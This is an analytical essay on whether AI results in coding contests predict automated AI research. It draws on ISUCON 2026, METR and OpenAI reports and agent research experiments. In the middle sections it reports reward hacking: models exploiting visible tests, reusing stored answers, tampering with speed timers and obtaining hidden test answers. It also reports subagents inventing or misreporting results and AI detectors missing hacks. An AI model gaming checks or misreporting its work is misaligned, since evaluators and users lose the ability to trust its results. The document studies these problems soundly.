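Some agents measured the wrong code. Qwen 3.8 Flash compared 20 versions of a kernel, but a cache caused every test to run the same one, so any differences between the results were noise. Qwen found the mistake and repeated the comparison. GLM 5.3 Flash edited one function while its speed tests called an unchanged function with the same name.

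These errors are easier to make in a large codebase than in a single contest file. Hill-climbing can't correct them by itself, because an agent learns nothing from comparing versions, however carefully, if the measurement doesn't involve its changes.

Agents also tried to finish too soon, and Infrathon's software told them to continue. In three runs that Hu and colleagues examined, the agents then improved their scores by 7%, 14% and 25%. The finding that 90% of runs improved in the second half therefore depends partly on that prompt. A contestant who knows time remains has a similar reason to continue, but an employee with an open-ended request has to judge when the work is good enough.

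### Contest-like tasks as predictors

*Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark from Navers Lab and Einsia.AI, allows a rough test of the prediction claim within engineering. Its 47 tasks include three sets of job-shop scheduling problems, in which a program orders jobs on a factory's machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. These closely resemble heuristic contest problems. Seven other tasks involve making software more efficient: three GPU kernels, three cryptographic programs and a memory allocator.

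Nine models worked on every task, each with the same search program and 100 attempts. The table gives each model's average rank among the nine (1 is best), calculated from the published rankings.

| Model | Scheduling | Software efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.3 | 5.4 |
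| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 7.7 | 5.1 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.55, which could be chance with only nine models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lead both columns, and without them the correlation is close to zero. Among the other seven, scheduling results were almost no help in predicting how well a model would make software efficient. OPT-BENCH showed a similar pattern for Kaggle tasks and NP-hard problems.

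Noise may hide a real relationship. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 on all 47 tasks twice, and its average position improved from 5.68, in the lower part of the table, to 3.54, which put it first. They used the second run. Because the other models' positions could also shift on a repeat, the correlation is too uncertain to show whether a relationship exists.

*Frontier-Eng* also reports that the chance of the t-th attempt beating the best result so far falls roughly as 1/t, and that the size of the k-th improvement falls roughly as 1/k. If improvements shrink as 1/k, ten of them add up to about 2.9 times the first improvement alone, and a hundred add up to about 5.2 times.

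The first pattern doesn't prove that agents learn from their history, because the last of t independent attempts of equal average quality would be the best with probability 1/t. But the researchers also found that long searches remained essential for difficult improvements, even though running several searches in parallel gave more variety. This agrees with Infrathon's result on whole systems.

### ISUCON 2026

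ISUCON, a Japanese contest, resembles an engineer's everyday work more closely than either benchmark does. Teams of one to three people have eight hours to speed up a slow web service on real servers. A benchmark program simulates the service's users and awards points for the actions they complete. The contest began in 2011. ISUCON (2026) planned for about 1,000 teams in its October event, but 856 registered and 662 completed at least one benchmark run.

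The organisers placed no limits on AI. whywaita (2026), one of the problem's setters, explains in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* that a complete ban would have been unenforceable, and that the setters believed the fastest team should win, whatever means it used. People practising on old problems had reported that AI agents quickly beat the original winning scores. The setters feared a contest over who could spend the most on coding agents.

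An ISUCON problem-setting team concluded that AI now speeds up code easily, so making code faster could no longer be the point of the problem. ISUCON problems had almost always contained a program that sends the database a separate query for every item in a list. The team left this fault out, partly because agents fix it almost instantly. The team also put much of the difficulty outside the source code, where competitors could find it only by examining the running servers.

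The service was a photo-sharing network with users in Asia, Europe and America. Every message between regions took an extra 100 milliseconds, and all the servers shared one database in Asia. Making each function faster would have helped little if the database stayed there, so the main decision was where to keep the data. Users who got quick responses invited more friends, so the simulation had more users on later days.

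That growth makes it hard to convert scores into differences in speed. A user who got through within 0.25 seconds invited two friends, and one who took a second invited 1.5. If every friend joined, stayed and invited others at the same rate, four rounds would turn one user into 81 at the faster speed and 39 at the slower one.

Teams also made fewer measurements than in a heuristic contest. A benchmark run simulates use of the service for one minute. The teams made 37,568 runs in total. Teams that completed at least one run averaged about 57 each, or one every eight or nine minutes.

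ichyo (2026), in *ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記*, the runner-up, used Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and published an account that carries an "AI-generated" tag. It shows where the points came from:

| Time | Main change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10:40 | None, the service as supplied | 3,628 |
| 12:27 | Complete rewrite, with all data except images in memory in every region | 92,537 |
| 13:02 | A second server for Asian users, faster signing of image addresses | 204,650 |
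| 13:21 | A separate high-priority process for copying data between servers | 273,384 |
| 15:40 | A faster check of uploaded photos and other fixes | 323,454 |
| 18:00 | Final result | 475,546 |

The largest step was a rewrite, on which the agents spent nearly two hours without a valid score. The first test of the new version failed because users could see posts that should have been hidden. An agent that hill-climbed in the ordinary way, keeping only small changes with an immediate gain, would not have taken this route. ichyo also had one agent write a description of the service and another design the new version from that description alone, so that the deliberately inefficient original would not influence the design.

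ichyo mostly watched and asked occasional questions, such as why one of the Asian servers was idle, and some of the questions led to improvements. pirosiki (2026), in *ISUCON2026に参加して学生2位でした*, describes a student team with a similar division of labour. Its members left the code to AI and spent the early part of the contest reading the manual and trying out the service. They finished 36th overall with 211,213 points, less than half of ichyo's score.

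According to a second-hand account by laiso (2026), *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい*, the winner, an engineer known as kawasy, ran Claude Code without interruption for all eight hours of the contest, apparently without needing to help it. The agent replaced the database with data held in memory on every server and calculated the image signatures in advance. If this account is right, the setters tried to require human judgement on the day, but the winning entry did not need it.

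The human contribution came earlier, when kawasy spent more than three months building the scaffold, testing it on past problems, writing new problems and designing the loop that evaluated changes, partly by studying work such as AlphaEvolve. One tool used the score history and remaining time to determine when a result was good enough to stop. This preparation may explain much of the difference between teams, since they all had access to strong coding agents. The result is therefore evidence about an engineer and an AI system together, and doesn't show how well the same agent would have done with an ordinary scaffold.

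laiso thinks this approach works well where the evaluation is clear, as in ISUCON, but is unsure whether it would transfer to developing applications for customers.

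## Whether high-scoring work is good work

A contest program has served its purpose once it gets its final score. Nobody has to maintain it or build on it, and nobody will use it for a purpose that the organiser didn't test. Engineers and researchers usually hand their work to people who do all of these things, so a high score is only a sign that their work is good. Experts can check how reliable that sign is by inspecting high-scoring work.

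### Expert review of code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) applied automatic tests and expert review to the same code. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real requests for changes to two large open-source projects. Each change had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The developers had also written automatic tests for their versions. The agent never saw these tests, and its code passed all of them in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points).

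METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and found none that a project could accept without substantial further work. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one was missing part of the function it was supposed to provide. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair a submission, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Since 26 minutes is about a third of the time the developers had needed, the agent's work may still have been useful.

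One request was for a function that cuts a piece out of a text and counts an emoji as a single character. The agent's function behaved exactly like the human-written one, but it was longer, repeated unnecessary checks and didn't use an existing function in the project that did part of the job. Tests that only compare outputs can't detect these flaws.

The sample was small, and the reviewers didn't work on the projects. METR (2026) addressed both problems in a larger study. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified and 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years earlier. They didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose changes they accepted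 34% of the time therefore scored 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to not fixing the bug. The maintainers also looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 bugs, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid code for only one. However, OpenAI has pointed out that tests from real projects can be too strict, because developers write them to check one specific change.

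METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance rates. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was only 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, so it is unclear whether the gap is widening.

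How much this gap matters for AI research depends on what the code is for. METR notes that the two projects in its 2025 study had unusually high standards. A script that runs a single experiment can do without documentation or good style, but a training system that dozens of people edit needs both. Incorrect code is a problem in either case, because an error in an experiment script can produce a false finding.

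### Cheating when the scoring code is within reach

The agent in METR's 2025 comparison couldn't see the tests, so it could hardly tailor its code to them. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the developers' own solution on GitHub, where the projects' code is hosted. In RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, agents could read the code that scored them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises METR's reports of models exploiting visible tests, reusing stored answers and interfering with the timer that measured their programs' speed.

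METR's 2025 study of GPT-5 found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%, according to *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming. That figure combines RE-Bench with HCAST, another set of METR tasks, in which agents generally can't see the scoring code, so it doesn't show how much more often a model cheats when it can see that code. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns that such rates depend on the tasks and the scaffold.

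Even a low rate of cheating is hard to detect automatically. *EvilGenie* reports that METR's AI-based detection missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs. At those rates, a check of the 789 runs would catch 15 of the 18 hacks but also flag about 35 honest runs. Most flags would be false alarms, so a person would have to read every flagged run.

### One model with three time horizons

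By 2026, cheating could change the headline result of an evaluation. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon depended on how METR counted these runs:

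| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The way evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators leave those runs out and 70% if cheating counts as success. None of these is necessarily the rate the model would achieve if it couldn't cheat. It might have been able to solve all four of those tasks honestly, or it might have cheated because it couldn't solve them.

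Leaving out the cheating runs also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limits. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Contest results are easier to interpret in this respect. OpenAI won both AtCoder finals the following month with a system built on a model comparable to GPT-5.6, and its score has not had to be reported in three versions.

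### Why contests are hard to cheat

A strange trick that produces shorter valid routes in Food Delivery is a good idea, but one that raises a research score may be a hack. AtCoder also has practical safeguards, which are usually much weaker in research.

| Contest safeguard | What it prevents | Closest equivalent in research |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder's server scores the program on hidden cases | Memorising answers or changing the scorer | Held-out data, which the researcher often stores and scores on the same machine |
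| Competitors must wait between submissions | Learning the leaderboard cases by trial and error | Usually none, since a team can check its validation score at any time |
| Limits on running time and file size | Buying points with a faster computer, or storing many answers in the program | A budget, which the team can spend mostly on its own method and not on the methods it compares |

With a 30-minute wait between submissions, a competitor can submit at most 480 times in ten days and sees little more than a total score each time. A research agent may check its validation score that often or more in a day, sometimes with access to each answer.

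Hidden cases protect the ranking, but competitors can still be misled by their public scores. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took programs that AI search systems had written for ALE-Bench problems and rescored them on AtCoder's private cases. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems checked. On one problem, ahc024, one system's search gained 1,606 rating points on the private cases, while another's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. The sample was only 30 pairs of runs and problems, but the 1,610-point loss is nearly half of the rating scale.

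Hidden cases also work better with a finely graded score. Heuristic contests rarely have ties at the top, but *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a 2025 contest for AI agents in which several quite different entries tied for the highest public score in one track. Two high-scoring entries then dropped by 18 and 26 points on the private cases, while an entry with a public score of 45 rose to 64. Scores often moved in steps of about 9 points, so some of these changes may reflect only a few tasks.

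Organisers can give engineering tasks the same protection. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 4 to 18 hours for each of 26 tasks in software, physical engineering, machine learning and scientific computing. A separate system then scored a frozen copy of the submitted work on hidden cases. Across 2,912 runs by 14 models, the researchers found 38 attempts (1.3%) to raise the score without doing the intended work. No attempt to tamper with the scorer raised a score, but eight attempts of other kinds earned some credit. The researchers cancelled that credit, and no model's rank depended on it.

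That protection took a lot of work. Experts designed the tasks, and agents told to cheat tried to break each one, sometimes with access to the scorer's source code. Three people had to approve every task. Cole and colleagues accepted 26 of the roughly 400 tasks that passed the automated checks. A company can do this much work for a goal it will pursue for years, but a researcher who asks a new question every week can't.

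These safeguards prevent cheating, but honest work can still score much lower on hidden cases. In Cole and colleagues' experiment, submissions scored about 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the ones agents could test. On the nine tasks where both sets came from the same source, the average drop was about 11 points, and on five of them it was at most 3. On tasks where the hidden cases differed by design, the average drop was about 24 points. AtCoder draws its cases from a single source, while research methods often have to work under new conditions.

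One task, for example, was to write a program that detects faulty bearings in machines it has no data on. Every submission got a perfect score on the provided data, so those scores couldn't show which version was best. Across this task and one on filling gaps in satellite images, scores on the provided data were 67 to 70 points higher than the hidden scores. The agents had expected a difference of 15 to 18 points.

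On two tasks, Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour and told some of them to test every change and keep the old version unless the new one was better. Those agents left their work unchanged more often but scored no higher than agents without the instruction. They tested on the same provided cases, so they learned little about how their work would perform in new conditions.

Scores on the provided cases were more useful for comparing systems. They ranked the 14 models in almost the same order as the hidden scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A score can therefore be a good guide to which AI system is better at a type of work, even if it doesn't reliably indicate whether a particular piece of work is ready to use.

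### Whether better checkers can close the gap

Supporters of the contest analogy can reply that the gap between scores and quality is temporary. If a language model can judge code as an expert would, it can score documentation and style too, and agents can improve them by hill-climbing on those scores. METR noted in its 2025 comparison that the gap between tests and expert review would be less likely to be a fundamental barrier if AI judges worked well on such qualities.

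AI judges agree with people fairly well on clear questions. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a model checking whether code broke a project's explicit rules matched the majority of human reviewers 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when two judges always agree, was 0.71. In Infrathon, an AI reviewer caught rule violations that output tests would probably have missed.

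Judgements of quality are less consistent. In *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), AI judges and two experienced developers counted the faults in the same 100 changes to Java programs, and the correlation between their counts ranged from 0.40 to 0.68. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a stricter judge on 292 human-labelled cases. It accepted none of the bad solutions but only 65% of the good ones. Such a judge is safe for screening code, but agents that rely on it will discard a lot of good work.

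Agreement on ordinary work doesn't guarantee that a judge will stay accurate when a system optimizes for its approval. Suppose a judge gives 3 extra points for a confident summary that adds nothing, and 2 points for a fix that makes the code more reliable. Hill-climbing will favour the summary. Repeated testing won't reduce this error as it would reduce false gains from noise, because the judge makes the same mistake every time.

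Experiments show that training a model on a rubric can raise its score while making its answers worse. A rubric is a checklist, and a judge model's verdicts on its items become the reward in training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised models' rubric scores on medical questions, but their scores on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A judge given no rubric preferred the answers from before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that an independent measure of quality rose at first, then declined as the rubric score kept improving.

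Rubric training can also produce real but uneven gains. In *Autorubric* (2026), the number of test answers that met every item on their checklist rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. Style and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. If the same pattern holds for research code, agents will learn to write better documentation before they learn to draw more reliable conclusions.

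Changing how checklist items combine into a reward helps somewhat. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rewarding a group of items only when an answer met every item in it recovered a third of the lost quality, and giving a single judgement for the whole list recovered nearly 40%. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random part of the checklist at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to learn a template that satisfies every item.

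These experiments trained the models, which probably exploits a judge's weaknesses more thoroughly than having an agent revise one program for a day. They also tested answers to questions, not research. Even so, both rubric studies that found a decline detected it with a separate measure of quality that was not used in training. A team that replaces expert review with an AI judge would need a similar independent check, and in the medical study that check relied on criteria written by physicians.

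## Research without a given score

Physicians can write criteria for medical answers because they already know what a good answer contains. Research often starts without such criteria, so the researcher decides what would settle the question, and other researchers later judge whether that decision was sensible. The evidence on how AI systems handle this kind of work consists of a few case reports and some figures that AI companies publish about themselves.

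### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings or remember them from training. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would review conference submissions.

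- The personas question was about stable patterns in a language model's behaviour, such as a formal or cautious manner. The agent had to find out whether changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could control such traits separately and in combination.
- The detector question was about models that make predictions from tables of data, for example in hospitals or banks. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off only when accuracy really drops, and to show why it depends on features of this type of model.

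Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had six days, a computer with web access, GPU credits, and $3,000 to spend on model use. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the original five-day deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no advice specific to either question. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve.

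The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1.

### Why the authors rejected them

The detector agent tested several warning signs inside the model. None of them worked, and the agent concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, knew from his own research that these signals don't work, but he objected to the general conclusion, which he called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

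The agent's paper recommended a simpler alarm instead, which closely resembled published methods. On artificially altered data, this alarm ranked a harmful change above a harmless one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On real changes, the figure fell to 60%, and the agent did not test the main rival methods there. The agent also wrote its own version of one rival, although the original code was public, so the alarm may have done better on the artificial data partly because that version was weak.

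The personas agent picked five traits by hand, including formality and cheerfulness, and its results did not hold when it expanded the list to ten. It measured a trait mainly by the share of a model's words that appeared on a list of words typical of that trait. But the agent had trained the model on text typical of the trait, so the model could score well by picking up the vocabulary. David Africa, the reviewer, called the measure weak and potentially circular.

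The personas agent's main claim was that its method beat a rival. When the agent gave the rival the same training budget, the advantage disappeared. The agent reported this honestly, but Africa could no longer see what the method was useful for. He did find it interesting that training a model on the style of harmful answers, without the harmful content, did not make its behaviour harmful more generally.

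Both agents settled on a direction far too early. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The detector agent considered six approaches and discarded all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data.

A small test can easily miss a real effect. Suppose an agent tests two ideas that work, and each test has a 30% chance of detecting a working idea. The chance that the agent discards both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. If each test had an 80% chance of detection, this would fall to 4%. In hill-climbing, by contrast, the danger is usually that a useless change looks good by luck.

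The AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the authors later raised. Across about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, but never went back to look for a better approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

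Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in these runs, though the agents still showed poor judgement. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agents caught five cases in which a subagent (a helper working on part of the task) had invented or misreported results.

### The detector question with a second model

A poor scaffold can make a good model perform badly, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own coding scaffold. They kept the same budget and time limit. Whenever the agent stopped early, a second copy of the model reviewed the paper, and the agent then resumed work.

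GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole model budget in just over two days and left almost 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying different ideas, so it had too little left to test its final choice on a large scale. The paper again made no new contribution and reported a negative result, but it improved on the earlier runs by using a dataset with a real change in it.

The rerun makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures. It doesn't show how the second model would have done on the personas question, which that model never attempted.

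### Failures that a contest would not reveal

Most of the authors' objections concern choices that a heuristic contest's organiser makes for everyone.

| Choice | What went wrong in the two papers | Who makes the choice in a contest |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The agent counted words typical of the trait it had trained | The organiser publishes the scoring formula |
| Test cases | The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificially altered data | The organiser supplies a generator |
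| Comparison | The agent used its own copy of a rival method and left rivals out of the real-data test | The leaderboard compares everyone on the same cases |
| Meaning of a failed idea | The agent took a few failures as proof that nothing would work | The competitor, but only to decide what to try next |
| Importance of a result | The agent polished findings that the reviewers thought had little use | The organiser, because any higher score counts |

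Contests do test some of the other skills that the agents lacked. A competitor who sticks with a weak approach or wastes half the time will rank lower, but can see from the higher scores on the leaderboard that something better exists. The detector agent had no such evidence, and after a few failures it stopped trying to build an alarm and argued instead that no alarm of this kind was possible. Such an argument would score zero on a contest problem like Food Delivery, which requires a route as output.

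The experiment provides less evidence about whether an agent can recognise a bad question, because the papers' authors supplied both questions. Agents that choose their own questions might do worse than these did, or better if they picked ones that suited their strengths.

### How much two cases can show

Two questions are a small sample, and both came from the same kind of empirical research. The reviewers had already answered the questions themselves and knew that an AI system had written the papers, which may have made them stricter. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design.

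Other features of the test may have held the agents back. The authors had spent months on their papers, while the agents had six days and no option to report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues also could not use Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities on AI research.

These objections don't explain the main faults. More time would not have helped agents that stopped early, and an unbiased reviewer could also object to a circular measure. The results are good evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 made poor research choices on these questions, but weak evidence about how often current models do so.

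Anonymous peer review would remove one source of bias but add others. In a 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. If each of ten weak papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, the company has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

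OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of developing an automated research intern. It defines this as an AI system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

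Under the definition, people make most of the choices that went wrong in the two rejected papers, so an agent could meet the definition and still fail a test like the one Kirgis and colleagues ran.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours on a bad idea still counts as one agent-workday.

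Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. But a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, fewer than 30% would be successes without help. Agents' true ability to work alone could be somewhat higher, because people may step in when an agent would have succeeded anyway. It could also be lower on the tasks that matter most, because the analysis left out every task with an uncertain outcome, and tasks with clear outcomes are more like contests than work whose value emerges months later.

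Researchers may still have to supervise agents even as success rates rise. For example, agents might improve from 30% to 50% on day-long tasks but still fail a quarter of half-hour tasks, so a person would have to check the results of both.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research activity, using a classification from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Writing code was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output.

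That share is a poor measure of who does the planning, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while its code takes thousands of lines. Planning would probably remain a small part of agents' output even if they made most of the decisions. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities is better evidence, although it is the company's own description.

### Anthropic's automation index

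Anthropic measures how much of the work its models do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced the R&D Automation Index, which rates tasks on Epoch AI's scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

- At AL3, AI "collaborates", performing large parts of a task under close human direction.
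- At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI identifies the problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without human involvement.

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. By subtraction, at least 64% was at AL3, where people still direct the work closely.

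IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. Separate Claude models then assigned the levels of AI contribution.

Using the same family of models as worker, investigator and judge risks biasing the results in one direction. Who wrote the code may also be clearer from work records than who had the idea, because a person can choose an experiment in an unrecorded conversation. Human raters could check a random sample of the ratings, and Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who will monitor measures like this one.

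The index can also rise faster than human effort falls. Suppose people closely direct 30 of 100 tasks, giving three instructions for each. A slightly better model needs only one high-level instruction per task, so all 30 tasks move from AL3 to AL4 at once. The share that Claude leads jumps from 0% to 30%, but people save only 60 short instructions. If they spend most of their time choosing tasks and checking results, their workload barely changes.

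A task can reach AL4 even if a person chose the question and decided how to judge the answer. Only AL5 includes identifying the problem, and Anthropic reports no work at that level. The two rejected papers were attempts at AL4 work, since each agent started from a high-level prompt and a person supervised. The index measures the division of labour, so it doesn't show whether the models would choose good experiments on their own.

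### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal data on training, computing capacity and unreleased models and interviewed staff between August and October. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

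These estimates cover the whole company's pace of improvement, which matters more than how much work agents do. But METR measured improvement with an index of benchmarks of easily verified tasks, and warned that this might overstate the real gains. If AI helps most with the work that benchmarks reward, the index will show a larger acceleration than a measure that included research judgement.

Diario Popular also reports that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, and that progress does not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described METR's conclusion similarly in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that METR thought the pace could increase further.

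In informal polls at Anthropic, some employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. That can be true while the company as a whole moves only about twice as fast. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, Amdahl's law gives

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) = 1.85

which is close to METR's central estimate. The real relationship is more complicated, since research also depends on computing power, but the example shows how unassisted work can limit the whole.

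Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says a majority of the evidence it found most informative was removed. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR's conclusions deserve more weight than a company's own statement, but less than a study that published its data.

### Turning research into score-given tasks

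The agents' poor judgement would matter less if people could turn most research questions into tasks with a given score. In the detector question, for example, an organiser could collect some datasets in which real changes lowered a model's accuracy and others in which they did no harm, then keep some of them hidden. The score would be how well an alarm tells the two groups apart. A second score could compare the alarm with the same idea applied to an ordinary model, to check whether the alarm depends on the special type of model.

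An agent could hill-climb on that task for six days, but the organiser would have had to choose the datasets, the rival methods and the measure, which are the choices the agent made badly. Anthropic's nine automated researchers worked on a task of this kind. Before they began, people had defined the measure as the share of the performance gap recovered.

The personas question would be harder to recast as a contest. The organiser would have to decide which traits matter, how to recognise them and what someone could do with a method that controlled them. A poorly chosen measure could do more damage once agents optimize for it. For example, hill-climbing on the agent's own word-count measure would favour models that repeat formal words over models that write formally.

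Another option is to use an AI reviewer's verdict as the score. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this because the reviewers consistently rejected both papers, which deserved rejection. But a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The agents also tended to add caveats after each review, which suggests they would learn to do that if the verdict were the only goal.

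Nobody has published a good estimate of how much AI research could take this form. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much is hill-climbing on clear objectives. Epoch AI's classification gives a rough guide. Building and running things is fairly easy to score, at least when a correct result is easy to recognise, and deciding what to work on is the hardest.

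The open-ended part of research may matter little for the pace of progress. A company that knows it wants a cheaper training run can gain a lot from hill-climbing alone, and METR found a large acceleration while people still supplied much of the judgement. But the remaining human work can then limit progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become a constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

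For now, people do most of the recasting. Agents may be able to take over part of it, since in both papers, the researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. The agents were worse at designing fair tests of those hypotheses. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after their pilot runs, it made broad changes based on a single example and did not fix the underlying problems.

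A direct experiment would give one agent a research question and have it write the scoring program, then let other agents optimize that score. Experts who had not seen the scores would judge whether the highest-scoring results answered the original question.

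## Contest results and forecasts of automated research

Forecasters have to make predictions without waiting for an experiment like that. They extrapolate AI systems' results on scored tasks, then estimate how much longer it will take to automate the work that has no score. Anyone who infers a date for automated research from an AtCoder result has to make the same estimate.

### Benchmarks and gaps

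The most explicit forecast of this kind accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". By their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer it employs, each completing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run, so a superhuman coder would still fall short of automated research.

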